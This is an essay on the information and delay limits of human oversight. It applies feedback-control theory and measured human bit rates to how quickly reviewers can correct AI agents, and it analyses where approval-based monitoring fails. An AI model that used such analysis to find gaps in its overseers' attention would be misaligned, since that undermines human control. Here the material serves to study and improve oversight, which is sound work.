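Suppose the valve delivers either half or one and a half times the cooling the operator asks for, with equal probability. If the operator asks for exactly enough to remove the error, either half of it remains or the tank overshoots by half. Asking for 80% of that amount works better, because either 60% of the error remains or the tank overshoots by 20%. This cuts the average squared error to a fifth, which is equivalent to multiplying the error's size by 0.447. The average squared error therefore stays bounded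 only if a is below 1/0.447, or about 2.24. If the tank's error triples at each step, the average squared error grows without bound even if the operator knows the temperature perfectly.

Ranade and Sahai express this limit in bits. The control capacity for the average of |x|^η is

C_η = max over d of −(1/η) × log₂ E[|1 + B·d|^η]

where E is the average and d is the correction per unit of error, −0.8 in the example. The controller can stabilise the system if C_η exceeds log₂|a|, and cannot if C_η is below it. For the squared error, the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²), where μ is the mean of B and σ its standard deviation. The valve has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, which gives 1.16 bits per step.

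Knowing B helps the operator. If the valve always delivered half the flow requested, the operator would soon learn to ask for double. If a gauge on the pipe showed in advance which of the two flows the next turn would produce, the operator could remove the whole error each time. More careful messages don't help here, because no encoder could repeat or protect a turn of the valve.

People who correct an AI agent by rewriting its instructions may face a similar limit. If the same sentence sometimes fixes a fault, sometimes does nothing and sometimes makes the agent overreact, even an overseer who observes the agent perfectly has a limited control capacity. Estimating that capacity would require measuring how widely the sentence's effects vary.

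### Stable systems and the price of accuracy

If a is smaller than 1 in size, log₂|a| is negative and the theorem sets no minimum rate. Errors then fade on their own, so the system stays bounded even without an overseer, though making it perform well still requires bits.

With one bit per step, Kostina and colleagues show that the smallest limit a controller can guarantee for the error is B/(1 − a/2), where B now stands for the largest possible disturbance. The same reasoning with R bits gives B/(1 − a/2^R). For disturbances of up to 0.5 degrees, the guaranteed limits in degrees are:

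| Bits per step | a = 0.9 (stable) | a = 1.5 | a = 1.9 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 0.91 | 2.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the stable system, one bit per step from the overseer cuts the worst error from 5 degrees to 0.91. In the unstable systems, a rate just above the minimum still allows large errors. With a = 1.9, for example, the error can reach 10 degrees at one bit per step. No rate brings the worst error below 0.5 degrees, because the latest disturbance always affects the system before anyone can respond to it.

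Yüksel quotes an older formula for Gaussian processes that splits the required rate into two parts. One part rises as the permitted error gets smaller. The other is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable growth factors, and it does not depend on the permitted error.

The case a = 1 lies on the boundary between stable and unstable systems, and in it errors accumulate but don't multiply. A clock that gains or loses up to a second each day can drift arbitrarily far from the right time if nobody sets it, but any information rate above zero is enough to prevent this. Someone who learns only whether the clock is fast or slow can keep it within about a minute of the right time by checking once a month, or within about twelve minutes by checking once a year. Many office errors resemble the clock more than the tank, and slow oversight lets these errors get larger but still keeps them within bounds.

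### What the theorem takes for granted

The minimum rate assumes ideal coding, in which every bit that reaches the overseer is about an unstable mode and halves the remaining uncertainty. A person reading a page of logs also takes in many bits about timestamps and file names, which don't reduce that uncertainty. A human therefore needs a higher rate than the minimum, often by a large and unknown factor.

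In rare cases the required rate is lower. Sahai and Mitter mention a system with a = 4 whose disturbance is always exactly +1 or −1. By the theorem, this system would need 2 bits per step, but 1 bit is enough because it identifies the disturbance completely. The theorem's rate is higher because it must be enough for every disturbance up to a certain size. An overseer who knows that only two things can go wrong may need less information.

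A fixed, known delay does not change the minimum rate, and Kostina and colleagues extend their result to constant delays. The delay does make the error larger, as the one-bit example shows. Without extra delay, the error stays within 2. If each correction takes effect one step later, the limit becomes 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and with two steps it becomes 5.75. The controller has to keep track of corrections that have not yet taken effect and predict where they will take the system. The tank operator who reacted only to ten-minute-old readings failed because they did not make this prediction. An operator with a good model and a record of earlier valve settings could have kept the error bounded, though the bound would have been larger than without the delay.

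Prediction requires a known model. Suppose the operator knows that the error is exactly 10 degrees, but knows only that the growth factor is between 1.8 and 2.2. One step later, the error could be anywhere from 18 to 22 degrees, an interval 4 degrees wide. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies the data rate needed to stabilize systems of this kind. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a control strategy that works over a rate-limited channel even when the growth factor is unpredictable and can be arbitrarily large at any step.

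### Can anyone count an AI system's unstable modes?

AI systems are not linear, so they have no fixed list of modes to add up. Nair, Evans and colleagues give a version of the theorem for nonlinear systems in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, but using it requires knowing a lot about the system. A known, smooth rule must give the next state from the present state and the correction. There must also be a target state where the system stays put under a constant input, and the controller must be able to steer the system there. They use the rule to calculate the Jacobian at the target, a table of how a small change in each variable affects every variable one step later. The Jacobian's growth factors of size 1 or more then go into the same sum of logarithms.

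This result describes behaviour close to the target. In a linear system, the same rate is enough to hold the state near a point, keep it inside a region or bring it back from far away. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that these are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems.

A coding agent has no obvious target state. Its state includes the conversation so far, the files it has changed and any outside services it has called. Its job is to change the files, so keeping the state fixed would be a failure. One could define the error as the distance from an acceptable course of work, but many courses are usually acceptable, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance.

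*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related measurement. It treats a loop in which each output becomes the next input as a dynamical system, and tracks how similar successive texts are in meaning. When a language model is told to paraphrase its last output at each step, the texts converge, but when the same model is told to negate it, they wander without settling. The model was the same in both cases, so the instruction made the difference. If that holds more widely, a developer can't publish a count of unstable modes for a model the way they might publish its size, because the count would also depend on the model's instructions, tools and surroundings.

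A more direct measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two almost identical starting points move apart. A system has a spectrum of these exponents, one for each direction, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) sets out how to apply them to a language model that reasons step by step. A positive largest exponent is a sign of chaos. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) finds chaos in some language-model loops. It also proves that the loop it studies must converge at a sufficiently high temperature, a setting that spreads the model's probability over more possible next words. But the bound it proves assumes the worst case at every step, so it does not locate the point at which measured chaos begins. The provable growth rate differs from the observed one even for this simplified loop, which runs entirely inside a computer.

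Even a positive exponent wouldn't show that an overseer needs information about the system. Chaotic systems can stay within bounds forever, so an overseer who only wants them bounded needs no information at all. The overseer needs it only to hold the system to a particular course. Two runs of an agent may also differ in every sentence and still both complete the task, in which case the growing difference between them doesn't need correcting.

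*Minimal Oversight* (2026) models delegated tasks as a stream of correct or incorrect symbols, without using modes. Oversight means choosing which channel each task goes through, under a cost limit. Suppose an unchecked task comes out wrong 10% of the time and a checked one 1% of the time, and the overseer checks half of them at random. If nobody records which tasks the overseer checked, the average error probability is 5.5% and the capacity is 0.69 bits per task. With a record, the capacity is about 0.73 bits per task. The model gives usable numbers, but it leaves out the error growth that the data-rate theorem deals with, because an error in one task doesn't make the next task worse. The paper leaves the fully adaptive feedback case unsolved.

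Engineers could still get a partial count by planting small errors in an agent's work, leaving them uncorrected, and measuring which ones grow and how fast. Each independent error that grows adds to the minimum rate, so the total can show that an overseer is too slow, but not that one is fast enough, because the engineers may have missed other errors that grow.

For a single agent, the total rate required may be tiny. Suppose a coding agent makes a wrong assumption and copies it from file to file, so that the number of affected files doubles every hour. Under the theorem, the overseer needs to supply about one bit per hour, and 10 bits per second is 36,000 bits per hour. If an overseer working at that rate fails, it is probably because none of those bits concerned the wrong assumption, or because they came after the agent had released the code.

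## How many bits per second can a person supply?

The estimate of 10 bits per second comes from people who were typing, solving puzzles or playing games, usually as fast as they could, and none of them was overseeing anything. Whether the number can be used in a calculation about oversight depends on what the experimenters counted.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, begin with a typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words per minute. At five characters per word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. If 26 letters and a space were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, and the typist would transmit 47.5 bits per second. But English is predictable, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that a character of English text carries only about 1 bit. The rate is therefore

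2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister and Zheng explained the result by saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10).

The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't affect the copied page. A rate in bits per second is always defined for a particular task and includes only the differences in behaviour that matter to that task.

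### Lamps, targets and tones

Psychologists began to measure such rates soon after Shannon published his theory. In 1952 William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, and varied the number of lamps from two to ten. Their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later with the signals measured in bits, and got a straight line:

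reaction time = a + b × H

This is the Hick–Hyman law, where H is the entropy of the signal, a is the fixed time it takes to see a lamp and move a finger, and b is the extra time per bit. Zheng and Meister give the rate as about 5 bits per second, which corresponds to a b of 0.2 seconds. If a is also 0.2 seconds, a choice between two lamps takes 0.4 seconds and a choice among eight takes 0.8. Because of the fixed time, the person transmits only 2.5 bits per second with two lamps and 3.75 with eight.

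In 1954 Paul Fitts had people move a hand rapidly between targets, and measured the difficulty of each movement as log₂(2D/W) bits, where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 1 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of 5 bits. Movement time again rises linearly with difficulty, as a + b × difficulty. Practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in bursts of about 20 seconds. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports rates between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second for people using a computer mouse.

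Fitts's bits measure how precisely the hand lands on a target. Under his formula, moving the mouse 16 cm to a "Reject" button 1 cm wide is a 5-bit movement. But if the reviewer can only choose "reject" or "approve", the click gives the system at most 1 bit.

In experiments on absolute judgement, people name a stimulus with nothing to compare it with. The experimenter might play one of ten loudnesses at random and ask which it was. According to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, people transmitted an average of about 2.5 bits per judgement (not per second) over many studies of such tasks, as much as naming five or six levels without error. George Miller based his well-known 1956 claim about the number seven on these averages.

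*Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (Laming, 2010) tabulates 1,720 judgements of ten tones between 68 and 86 decibels. The listeners named the right tone 52% of the time and came within one step of it 93% of the time. The mutual information between tone and answer is 1.65 bits, which is half of the 3.32 bits that perfect answers would carry and about as much as telling three loudnesses apart perfectly. Risk scores from 1 to 10 on a review form may well also carry much less information than the scale allows. Miller noted that people do better when stimuli differ in several ways at once, as faces do, so a reviewer who rates cost, urgency and reversibility separately might supply more bits than one who gives a single score.

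### Ten bits out of a billion

Zheng and Meister collected rates for a dozen activities. Some of these separate perception from movement, which helps show that slow movement isn't what limits the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 / 5.5, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards (226 bits) in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second, and still remembered the order five minutes later. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

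The eye takes in far more information than behaviour uses. One cone cell in the retina can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about six million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The ratio between what the senses gather and what behaviour uses is around 100 million, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained it. A larger monitor can put more bits on an overseer's retina, but with a ratio that large, the retina was very unlikely to be the bottleneck.

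The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister consider many of their figures reliable to within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar (2026) gather similar estimates from several decades in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and claim accuracy only to about an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's survey also contains higher numbers. In one experiment from 1956, people saw 16 drawings of objects for half a second, and most could name two. If each name is a choice from a thousand common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. That rate comes from a single glimpse, and nobody showed that people could sustain it for an hour.

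Most of the other figures also describe people at their best, and people seldom work near their capacity outside competitions and a few professions. As Zheng and Meister point out, a typist copying a page of one repeated letter conveys almost no information, because the source has almost no entropy. Similarly, an overseer watching a machine that is working normally transmits close to zero bits per second, even if they could transmit more in an emergency.

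### Why speech comes out at both 39 and 13

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues analysed speech in 17 languages and estimated that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits per second. People speak faster in languages where each syllable carries less information. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, estimated about 13 bits per second for conversations in English.

A language model estimated how probable each word was, given the conversation so far. A word with a probability of one in sixteen carries 4 bits. Over 54,958 uninterrupted stretches of twelve words, speech averaged 4.04 bits per word and about 3.3 words per second, which gives 13.2 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

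Bergey and DeDeo attribute the gap to context. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, so it carries many bits without context, but a listener half expects it after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". Their model could look back over more than half a minute of talk, while the earlier estimate still included much of this redundancy. That makes 13 bits per second the better figure for someone who has been following the conversation. It would be too high if people predict each other's words better than the model does, as they might with the help of gestures and shared memories, and too low if the listener's attention wanders and the model predicts better. The figure is an average for ordinary talk, in which some seconds carry far more information than others, so it doesn't show how much a person could convey if they had to.

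The same reasoning applies to an overseer who gives instructions. An instruction to run the tests again carries almost no bits if the agent was already about to do so, but many more if the agent was about to publish the code.

### Is a person a channel at all?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who has argued against the estimate together with Andrew Pruszynski, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he accepted the figure for conscious tasks, calling the argument there "pretty airtight".

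Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, in effect replies that a skilled solver of the Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn also requires finely timed coordination of grip, muscles, joints and touch, but this work only carries out a choice that the estimate has already counted. That seems right for an overseer who reads reports, since staying upright in a chair conveys nothing about the reports. The objection has more force for a pilot who takes over the controls, because the pilot's fast hand adjustments are the corrections.

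Another problem with the Hick–Hyman law is that its slope depends on how naturally the responses match the signals, which psychologists call stimulus–response compatibility. In 1959 J. A. Leonard replaced the lamps with vibrating keys, so that each finger felt its own signal and only had to press. Reaction time then hardly rose as the number of keys went from two to eight. Practice has a similar effect. In the same year Mowbray and Rhoades reported that after tens of thousands of trials, one person responded as fast with four choices as with two.

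If every response takes a quarter of a second, whether there are two keys or eight, the rate rises from 4 bits per second with two keys to 12 with eight. So the figure of 5 bits per second applies to people with moderate practice and a particular arrangement of lamps and keys, and can't be a fixed ceiling on human choice. An engineer may be able to raise the rate by putting each control next to the gauge it affects.

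In his 2003 article *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*, R. Duncan Luce went further, arguing that Shannon's theory treats the possible messages as labels with no structure, whereas the things people perceive vary in loudness, nearness and similarity to one another. If a fixed code shuffled every listener's answers about Laming's tones, so that "68" always meant 82, for example, the mutual information would still be 1.65 bits, even though nearly every answer would be badly wrong. Someone who knew the code could recover the original answers, but a machine that acted directly on the shuffled ones would nearly always act on a wrong answer.

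Laming accepts that a person in Hick's experiment is functionally a communication system. His own criticism is that deriving Hick's law from Shannon's theory also requires assuming that the person works at or near maximum capacity. In Shannon's proof, a system reaches that maximum by storing up long messages and coding them together, but people in a reaction-time experiment respond to each lamp as it lights. They would also be poor at storing signals. Laming reprints results in which students always responded correctly to the current signal, but students were correct only 69.8% of the time, and sailors 55%, when responding to the signal shown three places earlier.

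Shannon himself gave psychologists an early warning in an editorial called "The Bandwagon", where, according to *Information Theory and Cognition*, he expressed unease about arbitrary uses of his theory. Some researchers still think Hick was broadly right. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* treats a person as a channel, as Hick did, but without the elaborate coding. In its simulations, the time needed to decode a signal carried by the firing rate of neurons increases in proportion to the information in the signal.

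The limits in the earlier sections apply to oversight even if much of this dispute stays unresolved. They depend on the mutual information between what goes wrong and what the overseer does about it, which is defined whether or not the person works at capacity, and whatever happens in the brain. The critics do undermine generalizing from one task to another, since a rate measured with lamps is weak evidence about the rate in a control room. Luce's point also means that an overseer who supplies enough bits may still make bad corrections.

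### What an approval carries

A reviewer spends five minutes reading a change that an AI agent has proposed, then clicks "approve" or "reject". According to Zheng and Meister, people read English at 28 to 45 characters per second, so at 1 bit per character the reviewer may have taken in between 8,400 and 13,500 bits. The click carries at most one bit, and would carry no more if the reviewer had read for an hour.

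The system therefore receives at most 1/300, or 0.0033 bits per second, from this reviewer. By the data-rate theorem, a series of such answers can't be enough to bound an error that doubles in less than five minutes. (This assumes that the system ignores when each click arrives. A stop button that someone can press in any one of 300 seconds can carry about 8 bits, if the system makes use of the timing.)

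The reviewer's answer carries a full bit only if the reviewer rejects half the cases and is always right. It carries far less if faults are rare. If one answer in ten is wrong, each carries 0.531 bits, as in the coin-toss example, and it takes at least 1.88 answers to convey one reliable bit. In practice, people need more. In *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*, users of error-prone devices achieved on average 54% of the theoretical limit, which here would mean about three and a half answers per bit.

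Reviewers can get around the limit in several ways. A form that makes them choose one of eight reasons for a rejection can add as many as 3 bits to each rejection. A written instruction adds more. At the average that Bergey and DeDeo found for conversation, twenty words carry about 80 bits, and a fast typist can type them in ten seconds. Some of those bits reflect choices of wording that don't change the meaning, such as "please check" instead of "could you check", so the correction itself contains fewer. The instruction can still identify one file and one line among thousands, which a rejection can't.

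A series of yes-or-no answers can also supply a lot of information. In the game of Twenty Questions, which Zheng and Meister use as their first example, each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities. A reviewer with only two buttons could identify one fault among a million possibilities in twenty answers if the system presented suitable questions, but most approval screens show the same question every time.

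### Evidence in, corrections out

An overseer takes in evidence at one rate and issues corrections at another, and the lower rate limits what they can contribute. Output is the limit for the approval above, but input may be the limit when the overseer has a free-text box. A log of 100,000 characters takes between 37 minutes and an hour to read at normal speed, while the instruction that follows takes ten seconds to type. A search tool that finds the right page might therefore save half an hour, and a faster keyboard would save less than ten seconds. Skimming can triple reading speed to about 700 words per minute, but people understand less.

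The reading figure also assumes one bit per character, which is an estimate for English prose and can be wrong for logs. A log full of repeated lines has fewer bits per character, and one full of random identifiers has more, but people read those identifiers slowly and mostly ignore them.

*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) measured evidence and correction together. Eleven people used a joystick to follow a target moving along a line, and its course was more predictable in some trials than in others. People can follow a regularly swinging target from memory with little help from their eyes, so Lam and Zénon separated the movements that people could have predicted from those that corrected new errors. The corrections carried between 1 and 12 bits per second, and the rate was higher when the target was harder to predict. For ten of the eleven people,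 this information took about 230 to 270 milliseconds to pass from eye to hand.

This is the human figure best suited to a control bound, because it counts only new information that shows up in the person's corrections. However, the rate rose with the difficulty of the task, so 12 bits per second may not be the maximum. The target's path also didn't depend on what the person did, so the experiment didn't test whether people could keep an unstable system within bounds. The task was to follow a dot by hand, which is much more like steering a drone than judging a legal summary.

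| Measurement | Typical figure | Use in a control bound |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction in tracking | 1–12 bits/s | Suitable for steering by hand |
| Approve-or-reject answer | at most 1 bit per case | Suitable, after dividing by the time per case |
| Typing | 10 bits/s | Rough ceiling for typed corrections |
| Conversation | 13 bits/s | Rough guide for spoken instructions, not a ceiling |
| Reading | 28–45 bits/s | Rough ceiling for evidence in plain prose |
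| Absolute judgement | about 2.5 bits per judgement | Suitable for ratings on a single scale |
| Choice reaction | about 5 bits/s | Only for similar keys, signals and practice |
| Aimed movement | 5–12 bits/s | Only where the exact position is the correction |
| Input to the eye | over 1 billion bits/s | Unsuitable, since almost none of it reaches a correction |

The figure to choose also depends on what one wants to prove. A high estimate is safest for showing that a person can't keep up. The ten thousand independent variables that needed 17 overseers at 10 bits per second would still need four at 50 bits per second, a rate higher than almost any in the survey, so one person would fail on either estimate. But a high estimate doesn't help show that a person can keep up, because a typist's 10 bits per second doesn't show that a reviewer would supply even the one bit per hour needed for the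 coding agent with the spreading mistake. Showing that would require planting mistakes in the agent's own work, having reviewers look for them, and counting how often the reviewers' corrections match the mistakes.

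## How late can a correction come?

A correction that was right when the overseer decided on it can be wrong by the time it takes effect. Suppose the tank has good insulation and is 10 degrees too warm. Its temperature doesn't drift, so if the operator did nothing, the error would stay at 10 degrees. Every ten minutes, the operator reads the display and adds or removes enough heat to cancel the error it shows. With an up-to-date display, one correction is enough. With a display that runs twenty minutes behind, the successive errors are

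10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40, 30, 0, −40

The operator keeps cooling for twenty minutes after the error has gone, because the display still shows 10 degrees. Each of the next two swings is nearly twice as large as the one before. An operator who removes only 30% of the displayed error does much better. The errors are then 10, 10, 10, 7, 4, 1, −1.1, −2.3 and −2.6, and then they fade towards zero. A longer delay therefore calls for weaker corrections, and engineers can use control theory to calculate how much weaker.

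### Pilot and machine as one component

Before the Second World War, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan thought a mathematical study of piloted flight was almost impossible, because pilots change how they fly when they change aircraft. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) bases a simple model on this adaptability.

In their main example, a highly trained instructor pilot watched a screen that showed only the difference between a moving target and the machine's output. The pilot tried to keep this difference at zero by pressing on a stiff stick. A computer simulated the machine, and the experimenters varied how it responded:

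| What the stick controlled | What the operator did | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The output's speed | Pressed in proportion to the error | 0.14 s |
| The output's acceleration | Responded to how fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |
| The output's position | Added up the error over time | 0.18 s |

(The person in the last row was a different, relatively untrained operator.) In each case the operator supplied what the machine lacked, so operator and machine together behaved in nearly the same way. They acted like an integrator with a delay. An integrator accumulates its input, as a bath accumulates water. Apart from new movements of the target, the error then follows

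rate of change of error = −K × (error d seconds ago)

This is McRuer's crossover model, where K is the loop gain per second and d is the delay. Engineers call K the crossover frequency because an error that oscillates at K radians per second produces a response of the same size. The loop follows slower changes well and hardly responds to much faster ones.

The model leaves out what McRuer and Krendel call the remnant, the small random movements that the error doesn't explain. They estimated these delays by eye, sliding one trace over another until the two matched, so small differences between the delays mean little. *Manual Control II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives a typical delay of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds.

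### The limit for a system that stays put

At the boundary between stable and unstable, the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. Let it follow cos(ωt), whose rate of change is −ω sin(ωt). A sine wave is a cosine wave delayed by a quarter of a cycle. The equation therefore holds if the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle, so that ω × d = π/2, and if K equals ω. The errors die away only if

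K × d < π/2, or about 1.57

A loop at the limit of stability oscillates with a period four times the delay, so the operator's strongest correction always arrives as the error passes through zero, when no correction is needed.

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, K must stay below 5.2 per second, and a loop at that limit oscillates with a period of 1.2 seconds. With a delay of ten minutes, the limit on K falls to 0.157 per minute and the period rises to forty minutes. To avoid overshoot, an operator has to keep K × d below about 0.37. With a ten-minute delay, that means removing heat at no more than 3.7% of the displayed error per minute.

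The delay in these formulas includes the time to notice the fault and any wait while the overseer is busy, each of which has its own limits.

### The limit for an error that grows

In the tank with the stuck controller, the error grows at rate g without any help:

rate of change of error = g × (error now) − K × (error d ago)

Now K has a lower limit as well as an upper one. It must exceed g, or the growth outruns the corrections. At the upper limit the error again swings steadily, and putting such a swing into the equation gives K cos(ωd) = g and K sin(ωd) = ω. Dividing the second condition by the first gives

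tan(ωd) / (ωd) = 1 / (g × d)

For ωd between 0 and π/2, the left side is greater than 1, so a solution exists in that range only if g × d is less than 1. As g × d rises towards 1, the upper limit on K falls towards the lower limit, and beyond that point no constant K works.

Since g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, the delay has to be shorter than 1.44 doubling times. In other words, the error may grow by a factor of at most 2.72 before the correction takes effect. For a tank whose error doubles every ten minutes, the limits are:

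| Delay | Growth during the delay | K that works (per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 1.07 times | 0.069 to 1.5 |
| 5 min | 1.4 times | 0.069 to 0.27 |
| 10 min | 2 times | 0.069 to 0.116 |
| 13 min | 2.5 times | 0.069 to 0.081 |
| 14.4 min or more | 2.72 times or more | none |

At 13 minutes the operator has to get the strength of the corrections right to within about 8% either way, which is hard to do when turning a valve by hand. The table also explains the earlier result that an operator who read the display every ten minutes, and reacted only to readings that were already ten minutes old, could not stabilise this tank with any constant k. Each reading was between ten and twenty minutes old while it was in use, so the average age was 15 minutes, just over the limit.

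These limits apply to an overseer who must keep regulating the system, but someone who can safely end the process with one action has a different deadline. If the batch survives any error below 30 degrees, an overseer who notices an error of one degree has log₂ 30 = 4.9 doublings, or 49 minutes, to shut the tank down. The limit for gradual correction is 87 minutes for the coding agent that copies a wrong assumption into twice as many files every hour. A reviewer who arrives fifteen hours later can still revert everything, but may find 32,768 times as many affected files in a large enough project.

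### What prediction buys

The operator in these examples treats the displayed error as if it were current. An operator who knows how the tank behaves can respond instead to the error that will exist when the correction takes effect:

expected error = e^(g×d) × displayed error − effect of corrections already under way

If the model is exact and the delay is fixed, this keeps the error bounded, but disturbances still grow by a factor of e^(g×d) before anyone can respond to them.

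The effect of a small mistake in the model also grows with the delay. Suppose the operator reads the display, orders a single correction to cancel the expected error, waits until it has worked and reads the display again. The operator believes that errors double every ten minutes, but they double every nine. With a delay of 20 minutes, the operator expects an error of 1 degree to become 4 degrees, and it becomes 4.67. The correction leaves 0.67 degrees, which is less than the original 1 degree, so repeating the procedure works. With a delay of an hour, the operator expects 64 degrees and gets 102, so the correction leaves 38. Prediction has extended the longest workable delay from 14 minutes to about 23, and only a more accurate estimate of the growth rate would extend it further.

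People may predict their own movements in a similar way. *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* (Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna, 2022) describes a theory that the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, contains two models. One quickly predicts what a movement will feel like. The other represents the delays in nerves and muscles, and delays a copy of the prediction so that it can be compared with the real sensation when it arrives. Engineers call this a Smith predictor. In one experiment, people could estimate the position of a hand they couldn't see while an outside force disturbed it. The paper also mentions rival explanations that need no internal model. Whichever explanation is right, people have practised with their own arms since infancy, while an overseer may have known a new AI agent for only a week.

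The optimal control model of the pilot, from about 1970, includes such a prediction. In MIT OpenCourseWare's account, the operator sees a noisy and delayed display, estimates the machine's state, predicts ahead to compensate for the delay, and chooses corrections that minimise a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort. Unlike the crossover model, the model can represent imperfect attention. However, the modeller must adjust several parameters to fit the data, and the course slides include a warning in capital letters about building predictive models this way.

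### Moving and waiting

When delays are long, people often stop correcting continuously. In the 1960s William Ferrell had people operate a remote manipulator with transmission delays of up to about three seconds. Without being told to, they made a movement, waited for the display to catch up, and then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy avoids the growing swings because people decide on each movement after the display has stopped changing.

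A delay adds roughly its own length to each movement. If a task needs eight movements and takes 20 seconds without a delay, a three-second delay raises the total to about 44 seconds. A twenty-minute delay, which is possible for signals to Mars and back, raises it to about two hours and 40 minutes.

Move-and-wait works well when the system stays still between movements, as a block on a table does. In the unstable tank, the error grows during every wait. The operator who ordered single corrections was using move-and-wait with a forecast, which is why the forecast's accuracy mattered so much.

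### Less error here, more error there

A better choice of K or a better forecast changes which disturbances a loop suppresses, but no choice of either lets it suppress all of them. Engineers measure suppression at each frequency with the sensitivity S, the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. An S of 0.1 means the loop removes nine-tenths of the error, and an S of 2 means it doubles the error.

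Hendrik Bode, an engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, found that the logarithm of S has a fixed total over all frequencies. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, gives the two cases as

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0, if the system and its controller are stable by themselves

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × Σ Re(pᵢ), if they have unstable modes

Here Re(pᵢ) is the growth rate of unstable mode i. The formulas apply to a single linear loop whose parts stop responding at high enough frequencies, and they hold for every controller that stabilises it. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. If the system is unstable, there is already a pile of dirt when the digging starts. This trade-off is also called the waterbed effect, as in the subtitle of *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019).

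In the insulated tank, suppose the delay is ten minutes and K is 0.05 per minute, safely below the limit of 0.157. By the crossover equation, the operator cuts a disturbance with a period of eight hours to about a quarter of its size. But a disturbance with a period of 55 minutes becomes about 1.6 times as large as it would be without the operator. The operator starts to make disturbances larger when their period falls below about two hours.

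In principle a designer could spread the harm so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that nobody noticed. Stein replies that real equipment responds predictably only up to some frequency Ω, which he calls the available bandwidth and which depends on the hardware, including any human in the loop. Nearly all the trading has to happen below it. If a system has one unstable mode with growth rate p and the designer spreads the harm evenly, then

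S = exp(π × p / Ω)

Stein uses this to explain why people can balance long sticks but not short ones. If all the mass is at the top, a falling stick has a growth rate of √(9.81/L) per second, where L is its length in metres. He assumes a person can respond well up to about 2 hertz, or 10 to 15 radians per second. With Ω at 12.5, S is 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 3.2 for 45 cm and 12 for 10 cm. Stein says S rises sharply below a foot and a half, or about 46 cm. At an S of 12, an error of roughly 8% in the loop's response can make it unstable.

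This was a demonstration, not an experiment. Stein reports what he can balance himself, invites readers to try it, and asks them to accept the figure of 2 hertz. But a calculation from delay gives similar lengths. With a delay of d seconds, a hand that responds to both the tilt of the stick and how fast the tilt is changing can only balance a stick longer than 9.81 × d² / 2 metres. That is 20 cm for a delay of 0.2 seconds and 44 cm for 0.3 seconds.

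Stein also stresses that a loop around an unstable system is only locally stable, meaning it recovers from small errors but not from large ones, because real valves have a maximum flow. If the tank's extra valve can remove at most 2 degrees a minute, it can't overcome the growth once the error exceeds 29 degrees. With a ten-minute delay, the operator has to act before the display shows 14.4 degrees. After that, even opening the valve fully won't correct the error.

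### Testing people until they fail

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, tested the growth limit on people. Each person had to stabilise a simple unstable system while the apparatus steadily raised its growth rate until they lost control. The growth rate at that point depended mainly on the person's effective delay, as the condition g × d < 1 implies, so the task can be used to measure delay. If someone corrects in proportion to the error and keeps control up to a growth rate of 5 per second, their effective delay must be below 0.2 seconds.

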